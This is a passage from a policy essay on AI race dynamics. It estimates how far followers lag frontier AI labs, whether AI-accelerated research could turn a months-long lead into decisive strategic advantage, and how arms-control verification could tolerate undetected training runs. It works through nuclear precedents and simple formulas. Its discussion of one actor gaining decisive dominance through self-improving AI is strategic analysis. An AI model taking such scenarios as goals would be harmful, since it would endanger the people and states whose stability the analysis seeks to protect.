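- Chinese companies keep the chips they now rent abroad;
- both sides know roughly the same methods; and
- the followers continue to train models at full speed.

Changing these inputs moves the answer by several months. If the compute ratio is ten, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, IFP's rate gives a lead of about 11 months. But a ChinaTalk article puts the real American lead at about nine months and the time saved by following at more than 6.5 months, so the lag without following would be at least 15.5 months. The nine months that Tom's Hardware reported as possible in November 2026 would be partway to the lag without following, with distillation restricted but not stopped.

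The ChinaTalk article concludes that limits on American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not erase it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. At IFP's rate, halving the companies' compute would set them back 3.25 months.

Release delays work differently. If American companies held every model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also get their material for distillation six months later. The gap between released models might hardly change, while the Americans' unreleased models moved further ahead. In a simple version of this argument, *L* is the lag between released models when there is no extra delay, *d* is the extra delay, and *N* is the lag without following. The followers' real lag is then

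real lag = the smaller of (*L* + *d*) and *N*

With *L* at 7 months and *N* at 13.5, the results are as follows.

| Extra delay (months) | Lag between released models | Real lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

If the leader delayed its release by a year, followers would appear to have almost caught up when they were more than a year behind. A project that never released anything would not affect the published lag.

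If a hidden leader has ten or more times its rivals' compute, it is therefore more reasonable to assume a lag of 11 to 16 months than the published six or seven. The lag could be even longer if the leader had found a new method, because the estimate assumes that followers have the same methods from the start. Nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken to build a reasoning model if OpenAI had kept o1 secret, though DeepSeek had developed its own learning algorithm months before o1 appeared.

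A covert project might instead have fewer chips than the states it was hiding from. The estimate of 11 to 16 months would not apply to it, because most of that lag comes from the leader's advantage in compute. Its rivals could catch up much sooner if they kept their chips and research teams working. The nearest example is GPT-5.5, with which OpenAI matched the jump made by Mythos Preview within weeks of that model's announcement, without any help from it.

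## Could a lead of a few months still be decisive?

Followers have usually matched leading AI models within months, but people did most of the research behind those models. If AI systems take over that research, a leader might make years of progress before the nearest follower reaches the same point. Amodei raised this possibility in his 2025 essay on DeepSeek, writing that because AI can help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

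AI research may have begun to speed up. In November 2026 independent investigators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. At that speed, a seven-month lead equals about 14 months of progress at the old rate. At five to ten times the old speed, it would equal about three to six years. Nobody knows whether research will become that fast, or how long a state would then need to turn better AI into power that its rivals could not undo (the time *T*).

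### A thirty-year lead, compressed

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued that a lead could be decisive even if AI developed over several years without a sudden jump. He restates the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He reasons that for much of history a country could not dominate its rivals with a thirty-year lead in technology, but that it plausibly could during and after the Industrial Revolution, when technology changed much more in thirty years. If AI produces a similar revolution 10 to 100 times faster, the lead a country needs should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are fairly common.

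Kokotajlo then admits that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He had assumed that a leader could keep a lead of, say, three years while everything sped up around it. But if every project finds ideas ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many unshared ideas to stay three years ahead.

He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead discovers only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public sources, most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance grows slightly, but the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

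Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible if progress is concentrated. He thinks it would probably be enough for one company to do 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had objected to Bostrom that new technologies usually spread. He agreed that a major power could pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", but doubted that a company could do the same.

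### What a speed-up does to a lead

The cars can be put into numbers. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research *s* times faster, and the follower is *L* months behind. When the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up, the leader has made

gap = *s* × *L*

months of progress, counted at the old pace. With a six-month lead and a fivefold speed-up, the gap is 30 months, or two and a half years.

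This assumes that the follower still works at the old pace. If it works *f* times as fast, it needs only *L*/*f* months to reach that level, so the gap is *s* × *L* / *f*. For a six-month lead and a leader working five times as fast, the results are:

| Follower's speed | Months to reach the level | Gap in months of old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 30 |
| 2 times faster | 3 | 15 |
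| 5 times faster | 1.2 | 6 |

In the last row, both sides speed up at the same time, perhaps because the leader sells the AI that does the research. This is the situation in Kokotajlo's wind analogy. The leader is no further ahead in capability than before, and the follower closes the gap in 1.2 months instead of six.

In the first row, the follower's research speeds up only after six months, when it has built an equally good AI. If its research then also runs five times as fast, the follower stays six months behind in time and 30 months behind in progress. A follower whose research never sped up, perhaps because it had too few chips, would fall behind by another four months of progress every month.

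Theft changes the result most. If the follower steals the leader's model after two months and needs a third month to get it running, the leader will have made 15 months of progress and the follower will have acquired 10. The gap is five months of progress, which the leader now makes in one month. In general, a theft cuts the gap to *s* times the delay before the thief can use the model, so even a short delay matters if research is fast enough.

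The thief also needs chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments. Human researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If the same were true of AI researchers, a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would work at three times the old pace while the leader worked at five times, and the gap would start to grow again. It would probably grow faster than that, because the thief could also run fewer AI researchers.

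### How fast could AI research become?

If AI could do all of AI research, a reasonable guess is that progress would become five times faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites a survey of five researchers, who expected full automation to make overall progress between 2 and 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5.

Forethought, a research organisation, defines full automation as replacing every human researcher in a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Together they would do 900 times as much intellectual work. Forethought's median estimate is that software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else except compute, would improve only eight times as fast. The company would have no more chips for experiments than before, and researchers working in parallel would duplicate some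 of each other's work. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold speed-up in software amounts to a fourfold speed-up overall.

Forethought then simulates a feedback loop in which better software makes the AI researchers better and they improve the software again, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. Forethought's median estimate for *r* is 1.2, and it gives a 60 percent chance that progress keeps accelerating, at least at first. The process ends when software approaches the limit of what is physically or mathematically possible, which Forethought guesses is 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates.

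| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

By these estimates, if a leader had fully automated its research and its nearest follower was four months behind, the leader would have a 40 percent chance of making three years of progress before the follower reached the same stage. Three years is about how long it took to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first ChatGPT.

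Forethought has little confidence in its exact numbers, which depend heavily on guesses about the limits of software. It also assumes that the company never pauses to check whether its new systems are safe, and it leaves out growth in compute, which would add to the speed. The forecasters Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much less. They doubt that such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is about one year of progress at the recent rate. If they are right, a leader could gain at most about a year's worth of progress, however fast it got there.

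Even Forethought's faster outcomes are slow by Kokotajlo's historical standard. To make thirty years of progress in six months, research would have to run 60 times faster, and Forethought does not expect it to run even 30 times faster over a full year without a major new approach to AI. But AI has recently advanced much faster than most technology did in the industrial age, so a few years of AI progress may be worth as much as thirty years of progress in steam engines.

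### From better AI to power

A state also has to put its better AI to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this is the slow part. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products, which can happen only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. They give the example of factory owners, who took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

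Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies a similar idea to states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, more than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power because it had more engineers who could apply new machinery in many trades. By this reasoning, a country six months ahead in AI would need decades to turn its lead into economic dominance, which would give its rivals plenty of time to catch up.

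Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer another reason for doubt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding a more efficient way to train a model, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI might quickly get better at improving AI without getting much better at running a factory or an army.

Those who think a short lead could be decisive can answer that some kinds of power don't have to spread through an economy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers two routes to dominance, according to thezvi's summary in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. On the economic route, AI does most work, so the country with the most computing power has the largest workforce. On the military route, AI gives a country "superweapons" such as advanced drone swarms, new electromagnetic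 weapons or decisive cyberattacks.

Only the last of these, hacking, could plausibly work within a few months. A country needs factories to build drones and data centres to run an artificial workforce, but it can immediately copy a program that breaks into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. That works best if the defenders have equally good AI, which is why Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. A state that meant to attack its rivals would not give them early access.

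Rivals might also act before they were attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to dominate them, and call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), three RAND analysts questioned whether threats of sabotage would deter states as reliably as nuclear weapons do. But both sides assume that a state that fell behind would still have some months to act. A leader could therefore count on its lead only if *T* were shorter than the time its rivals needed to notice the danger and respond.

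### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it did not achieve lasting dominance. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe in those years. In 1948 it blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, so the Americans flew in supplies. They had no means short of war to stop the Soviet bomb project.

For sceptics, this shows how little even a revolutionary weapon can achieve in four years. The United States invented the bomb years before it had the military force to make it decisive. It had only nine bombs in 1946 and around fifty in 1948. It also needed bombers and trained crews to deliver them, and a war would have exposed Western Europe to the Soviet army.

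The United States never tried to use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet project, so we don't know what would have happened if it had. That weakens the comparison somewhat, but any future leader would also have to choose between attacking its rivals and letting them catch up, and American leaders with a four-year lead did not attack.

AI also differs from the atomic bomb in that a model can help to build its successor. If that sped up progress fivefold, four years' worth would take less than ten months. A leader could then design better weapons sooner, but that alone would not make factories build them five times as fast. The nuclear monopoly is therefore good evidence that a leader needs more than an invention, but we can't infer from it how much more a leader would need if its main weapon were software.

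### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most of the measurements come from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company was delegating more and more of its AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up the work. Its AI systems could not yet design and build their own successors without help.

Outsiders then tried to work out what such reports mean for the speed of progress. Anthropic reported, for example, that its staff added eight times as much code per day to its products and tools in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated that this implies each researcher was getting more than twice as much done, assuming the code was as good as before (Kwa 2026). The increase in research is smaller than the increase in code because coding is only part of research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree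 with his assumptions.

The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw unreleased models' scores, data on computing power and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their findings at length and compares them with Anthropic's own estimates in the safety documents it publishes with its models.

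| Who | What they measured | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff in informal polls, October 2026 | Their own productivity with the best internal model | 12 times |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Output of each researcher, inferred from the amount of code | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic, September 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 | Pace of improvement in its models | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | The same | About 1.7 times |
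| METR, November 2026 | The same, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The top rows describe people and the rest describe models, so they don't contradict each other. A researcher who writes code twelve times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish. METR also considered the polls very weak evidence, since staff answered them with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's February risk report, judging that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the company relied on a small and loosely worded survey.

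METR based its figure of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose nearly twice as fast after October 2025 as it had before. After allowing for other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

It is harder to show that AI caused the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have been working about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times.

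A new kind of model can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research, so the cause of faster progress can be uncertain. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that the arrival of reasoning models seemed to explain this. These models made a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models can't easily explain METR's result, though, because most of its comparison period came after their introduction in September 2024. Another new method might explain it, and METR thinks causes besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

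The index may also exaggerate the change. It relies on well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. It could instead understate the change if AI soon takes over more of the work. So far, the staff mostly use AI as an assistant, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that AI can't yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of training.

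Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that full disclosure could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, a follower would want to copy the details of the speed-up.

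Anthropic might benefit from appearing fast, because it was about to sell shares to the public. But METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with the company's private data and found that the report understated the acceleration. Outside experts had also expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies automated AI research, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Anthropic's position changed within days of the report. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November, it published the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, which stated that the model did not meet this threshold but called the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors the next day that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future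 models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A sustained doubling is therefore likely but not certain, and no comparable outside study exists for any other company.

Applying METR's estimate to a seven-month lead gives a gap of about 13 months of progress at the old pace, with a confidence interval of 10 to 20 months. Even this assumes that followers have not sped up at all, but they probably have, because they can buy or copy much of the AI that helps the leaders write code.

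But followers cannot get the leader's newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Their scores raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. Part of the speed-up now goes only to the leader, like a wind that pushes only the front car in Kokotajlo's analogy.

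### Would the speed-up feed on itself?

If research speed doubles and then stays constant, a lead becomes twice as valuable. The larger fear is that research will keep getting faster as each model helps to build a better one. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if it continues without growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

Their condition combines two effects of better algorithms on further research. First, a company that has already found the easy improvements has to look harder for the next, although old ideas can also help with new ones. Second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find more improvements. Let *a* be the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises, through the first effect alone, when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. Let *c* be the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithms become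 1 percent more efficient, and *b* the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capability rises 1 percent. Progress then accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.5. If *b* is 0.8, the total is 0.8, so progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people and chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *b* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, so progress speeds up even if the company adds neither.

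Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the feedback to sustain an acceleration by itself. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they calculate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. So the feedback was probably too weak, but they say it has recently become stronger.

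They published this in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, but the two results are compatible. Anthropic's progress could double while the company was buying chips for experiments and hiring, and still slow down if the buying and hiring stopped. Forethought's estimate of a 60 percent chance of further acceleration applies to a later stage, when AI does all the research.

A shortage of chips or data might stop the feedback before then. METR saw no sign that either shortage, or a lack of new ideas, would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Thezvi considers the company's progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that can build its successors less than a year away. That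 extrapolation assumes no bottleneck appears, which METR could not establish.

An obvious acceleration is also an unreliable sign that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size in later models. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is still below 1. To tell whether it has passed 1, outsiders would need to know how much AI contributes to research, how well improvements carry over to the next model, how long each development cycle takes and how quickly further progress becomes harder.

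### What would make past catch-up good evidence?

The lags recorded since 2023 are weak evidence of how far behind followers would be when AI does the research. Followers kept up while the leaders' research ran at up to about twice its earlier speed and the leaders sold most of their tools. If research ran at five times that earlier speed and one company kept the best tools to itself, followers might still be seven months behind, but those seven months would contain nearly three years of progress at the earlier pace.

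A lag that shrinks as research speeds up would be much stronger evidence. If research moves at twice the old pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of 14 months of progress at the old pace. At five times the old pace, followers would have to be less than three months behind to keep the gap the same. If they managed that, it would suggest that the speed-up spreads to followers as earlier methods did. If the lag stayed at seven months, the gap would grow to 35 months, even though a chart of release dates would show no change.

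The comparison would have to include unreleased models, because leaders may stop selling the ones that help them most. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's released models alone can be read as showing steady progress except for a single jump with Mythos. The comparison would also have to include followers with much less compute than the leader, because OpenAI's rapid match for Mythos Preview showed only what a rival with similar resources could do.

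## Does quick catch-up let states tolerate some undetected training runs?

States have signed arms-control agreements knowing that some violations might go undetected. They have usually asked whether they would detect a violation large enough to matter while they could still respond. If rivals can match a secretly trained model within a few months, fewer violations matter by that test. States could then accept weaker monitoring, but only if catching up would deny the cheater its gain.

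### What counts as adequate verification

"After Detection—What?", by the American strategist Fred Iklé, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when the debate on arms control was mostly about how to detect violations. Iklé thought the debate neglected what happens after detection. He argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains, so a state that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response will cheat even if others are likely to find out. He had made the same argument in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*.

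*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts the two kinds of military response that Iklé distinguished. Restorative measures return both sides to the military situation before the agreement. Punitive measures go further, for example through a military build-up that leaves the violator worse off than before. Iklé doubted that restorative measures would deter many violators, because a cheater who faces nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Matching a secretly trained model is a restorative measure, because it ends the cheater's lead without punishing the cheater.

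Also in 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy, as Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026). American governments of the 1970s similarly judged violations by their military effect. According to *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence could detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating in time for the United States to respond effectively. Later writers often associate this test with the American negotiator Paul Nitze.

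Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that the test put the Soviet Union in a "double bind". Cheating too small to notice would not be worth the political risk, and if the cheating were large enough to matter, others would see it in time to act.

Brown's argument depended on both sides having very large arsenals. One proposal for ending the production of bomb material would have accepted monitoring that could miss secret production equal to 1 percent of the American stockpile each year. That was enough material for at least 1,000 weapons, but it would hardly have changed the balance between the superpowers. Brown warned that a president who called this monitoring adequate would probably make the front page of the New York Times.

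Other Americans rejected the test. Some argued that a state loses the credibility to object to large violations if it tolerates small ones. Others presumed that the Soviet Union was cheating, and pointed out that nobody had ever found anything it had successfully hidden. This is true by definition, so no evidence could have changed their minds. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" rather than "adequate" verification, with less room for ambiguity.

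No calculation can fully settle such a dispute. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley observes that neither came from a technical expert.

Evidence can still inform that judgement. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed four things to consider: how hostile the parties are, how much danger a violation would pose, how easily others could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. Evidence of quick catch-up bears mainly on how easily others could respond.

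### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. To plan inspections, it has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors must detect the loss. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates a "conversion time", the time the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

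| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates are cautious because they assume the state has already built the plants it needs, tested the process and prepared the rest of the bomb. The IAEA uses them to set its requirements for timely detection. Its traditional goals range from one month for the material closest to a weapon to one year for the material furthest from one.

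An AI agreement could copy this method. The significant quantity would be an amount of training compute, such as the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The conversion time would be the time a state needs to finish a forbidden model, given what it already has.

DeepSeek's figures suggest that the starting point matters a lot. The 512 chips that trained R1-Zero and R1 in about twelve days would have needed about seven and a half months to train the base model. Inspectors would therefore have to check a state that already has a good base model much more often than one that doesn't, just as they would check a state with plutonium metal more often than one with only low-enriched uranium.

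A compute threshold would be less reliable than a plutonium threshold because the compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Also, no one knows how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous.

Inspectors could not currently meet such goals for AI. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. States that sign an agreement sooner will have to tolerate some risk of undetected runs.

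### When does cheating not pay?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to train a forbidden model in secret. Let *G* be its gain if nobody detects the run, *C* its loss if somebody does, and *q* the chance of detection. Its average result is

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *C*

Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which is the case when

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

If the loss is 10, in whatever units the government uses, the chance of detection has to exceed the following figures.

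| Gain from an undetected run | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Quick catch-up lowers the required detection rate only if it lowers the gain, *G*. If a shorter lead cuts *G* from 10 to 2, inspectors could miss about four runs in five and still deter a government that reasons this way. But if a few months' lead can bring lasting dominance, *G* may still be 1,000 however quickly rivals catch up, and inspectors would have to detect more than 99 runs in 100.

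The same formula helps explain an old disagreement about nuclear tests. According to SIPRI, some people wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting a secret test, while others thought a 30 percent chance might be enough to deter one. Under the formula, a 30 percent chance is enough if the gain is less than about 0.43 times the loss, and a 90 percent chance is enough if it is less than nine times the loss. Two experts who agree about what seismographs can detect could therefore disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable because they estimate the gain and loss differently.

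Inspectors can combine several detection methods, so no single one needs to be very reliable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and whistleblowers. If three methods each had a 30 percent chance of detecting a run and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66 percent. But a violator might defeat several methods at once. For example, building a data centre inside a power plant could disguise both its electricity use and its heat.

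It is less clear that quick catch-up lowers *G*. *G* is the gain from a run that nobody detects, and rivals won't rush to match a model they don't know exists. Catch-up reduces only the gains from uses that would reveal the model, such as selling it or attacking openly. A government that secretly used the model for espionage or further research could keep its lead for as long as the model stayed secret.

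Quick catch-up could also lower *C*. Roberts warns that members of a treaty may be unwilling to enforce it when another member's cheating does not endanger them. Middle Eastern states, for example, showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in making Iraq comply. If governments came to believe that secret training runs achieve little, they might not punish them. If *G* and *C* both fell from 10 to 2, inspectors would still need a 50 percent chance of detection. If the other states only caught up and imposed no penalty, which is the situation that worried Iklé, *C* would be zero, and cheating would be worthwhile unless detection were certain.

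SIPRI considers game-theory models too simple for real verification problems. Governments cannot measure *G* or *C*, and they may misjudge *q*. The inequality is more useful as a test of arguments for tolerance, which must show that catch-up reduces the cheater's gain by more than it weakens the will to punish.

### How long would the cheater lead?

The test of the 1970s also required detection in time to respond. Suppose a forbidden run takes *R* months, other states detect it *D* months after it starts, and they match the model *F* months after detecting it. The violator has its model after *R* months and loses its lead after *D* + *F* months, so

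lead = *D* + *F* − *R*

If other states detect a four-month training run two months after it starts and need another seven months to match it, the violator leads for 2 + 7 − 4 = 5 months. If they need only three, the violator leads for one month. Verification is adequate if this lead is shorter than *T*, the time the violator needs to turn it into power that others cannot undo.

The formula also implies that inspectors have to detect the run less than *T* + *R* − *F* months after it starts. The table gives these deadlines for a four-month run.

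| Time needed to exploit the lead | Deadline if others need 7 months to match the model | Deadline if they need 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months before the run starts | 2 months after it starts |
| 3 months | The day it starts | 4 months after it starts, as it ends |
| 6 months | 3 months after it starts | 7 months after it starts |

For each month faster that honest states can catch up, inspectors have another month to detect a secret training run. If the deadline for detection falls before the run starts, inspectors would have to notice the preparations, such as the diversion of chips.

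Daley argues that detecting a run only after the violator has trained and copied the model provides information rather than warning. That is correct if the aim is to stop the run, but honest states that can catch up quickly could still use the information to deny the violator most of the run's benefit. In the last row of the table, they could learn of the run almost three months after it ended and still respond in time.

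A later deadline for detection could also allow less intrusive inspections. Daley expects states to restrict access to their data centres for fear of espionage, which leaves doubts about compliance and leads other states to demand more access. In AI, what inspectors learn about how a laboratory trains its models could help a rival catch up. If states have more time to detect a violation, they may be able to rely on methods that reveal less.

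These examples may understate the violator's lead, because followers might need much longer to match a hidden leader than the published lags suggest. If *F* is 13 months, the lead is 11 months instead of one.

Detection can be slow too. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014) records that inspectors basically discovered Iraq's extensive illegal nuclear activities only when they gained access after the first Gulf War. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production came to light after a leak killed people living nearby. If other states took a year to detect a secret run and three months to match it, the violator would again lead for 11 months.

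Governments also have to agree on what happened before they act. Ifft, a former American arms negotiator, says responding effectively to violations is probably the weakest part of verification. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to win support for the claim, and many of its allies concluded they could not trust American evidence. In the best case, where the violator's lead is one month, a three-month dispute of this kind would extend it to four.

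If both sides are equally well equipped, matching a model should take as long as training it did. *F* then equals *R*, and the violator leads for as long as the honest states took to detect the run. To shorten that lead, the honest states need more chips than the violator, better methods, or information from the violator's project.

### Can honest states stay ready to respond?

Honest states can respond quickly to a violation only if they keep enough chips and skilled staff in reserve to begin a large training run soon after they detect it. But a state with such a reserve looks much like one that is preparing to cheat, so each side could reasonably fear the other's reserve.

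The same problem arises in nuclear disarmament. Ifft expects that if nuclear powers reduce their arsenals to very low levels or zero, at least some will insist on keeping the means to rebuild them, such as laboratories, weapon components or bomb material. He calls this "virtual deterrence". States would have to negotiate limits on these reserves and, logically, verify them. Ifft does not think this is impossible, but he expects trouble over materials and activities that also have civilian uses.

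Civilian uses could make a reserve of AI chips easier to accept. States could use the chips to run existing models at monitored sites, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, and switch them to training if another state cheated. Civilian use would offset some of the reserve's cost, and inspectors could watch for the switch once they could reliably tell the two uses apart.

But a reserve also helps a state that decides to cheat. If better preparation halves the time both sides need, *R* falls from four months to two and *F* from three months to one and a half. If detection still takes two months, the violator's lead grows from one month to one and a half. When everyone is well prepared, detection speed matters more than catch-up speed.

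Skilled staff may be harder to keep in reserve than chips. Researchers who cannot train frontier models may leave or lose practice, while the violator's team keeps learning. States could let their researchers work on models below the ceiling, but this would not give them experience with the largest ones.

Iklé thought that states wanting to deter cheating had to accept higher defence spending and risk more intense military competition. In an AI agreement, they would also have to pay for a response they hoped never to need and convince potential violators that they would use it. Declared reserves at monitored sites seem a workable compromise if inspectors can quickly notice when a state begins to train on them, but such reserves do little about a hidden cluster that takes a year to find.

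### What happens when everyone reaches the cap?

A cap on AI capability stops the leader immediately but lets followers keep improving until they reach the cap. A critic raised this problem in the debate over "Plan A", the negotiated slowdown in the scenario *AI 2040*. If states agreed to build nothing more powerful than Claude Mythos, China could still build a model as good as Mythos. If the agreement then collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be in a position to build superintelligence, instead of one or two American companies.

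The faster followers are, the sooner they would catch up with a leader that has stopped at a cap. A seven-month lead would disappear about seven months after the leader stopped. In an open race, followers can stay seven months behind for years because the leader keeps improving.

A lead also protects its holder against cheating. A follower seven months behind must reach the leader's level before a secret project can put it ahead. Once everyone is at the cap, any successful run beyond it puts the violator in front. A leader that expects quick catch-up therefore has a reason to demand stricter verification as the others approach the cap.

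Rough nuclear equality made small violations easier to tolerate in the 1970s. Each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, so a few extra weapons gave neither side much advantage. States with equally good AI have no such protection if one of them secretly builds a much better system. Daley similarly argues that an AI race may offer no comparable basis for restraint if it might produce a lasting monopoly.

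The former leader would keep some advantage, because a cap on models does not take away its chips. If the agreement collapsed, a country with ten times its rivals' compute could probably rebuild a lead of about 11 months, based on the Institute for Progress's rate.

*AI 2040* describes a hypothetical covert project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips in 2029, when the world would be using about 100 million for AI research and development. Honest states with 200 times as much compute should be able to overtake such a project soon after detecting it. Plan A also relies more on adding compute than on new algorithms, partly because algorithms could leak to a covert project.

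These advantages give the leader a reason to accept a cap if it values the safety or stability the agreement brings. But they will not persuade a leader that expects its current lead to become decisive, because it would gain more by continuing the race.

### What if nobody can control the system?

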